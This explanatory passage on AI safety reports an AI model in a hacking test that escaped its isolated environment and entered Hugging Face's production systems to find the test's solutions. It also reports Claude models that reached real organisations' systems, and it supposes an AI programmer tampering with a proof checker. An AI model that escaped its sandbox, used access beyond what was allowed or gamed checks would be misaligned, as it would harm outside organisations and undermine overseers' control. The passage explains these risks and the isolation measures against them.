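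AI systems can also act on the world in unwanted ways without modelling anybody's wishes. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment and reached the internet. It then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. This required an understanding of computer networks, but not of what Hugging Face or its customers wanted. In a separate review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems through a wrongly configured environment. The models treated those systems as part of the exercise.

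An AI programmer with a fixed formula might similarly tamper with the proof checker to get a program accepted, if it can reach the computer that runs the checker. The formula does not forbid this because it covers only the finished program, so limiting what the programmer does while searching for one requires isolation. Krentsel and colleagues say that blocking outgoing network connections and access to production passwords and keys would have been enough isolation in the July incidents.
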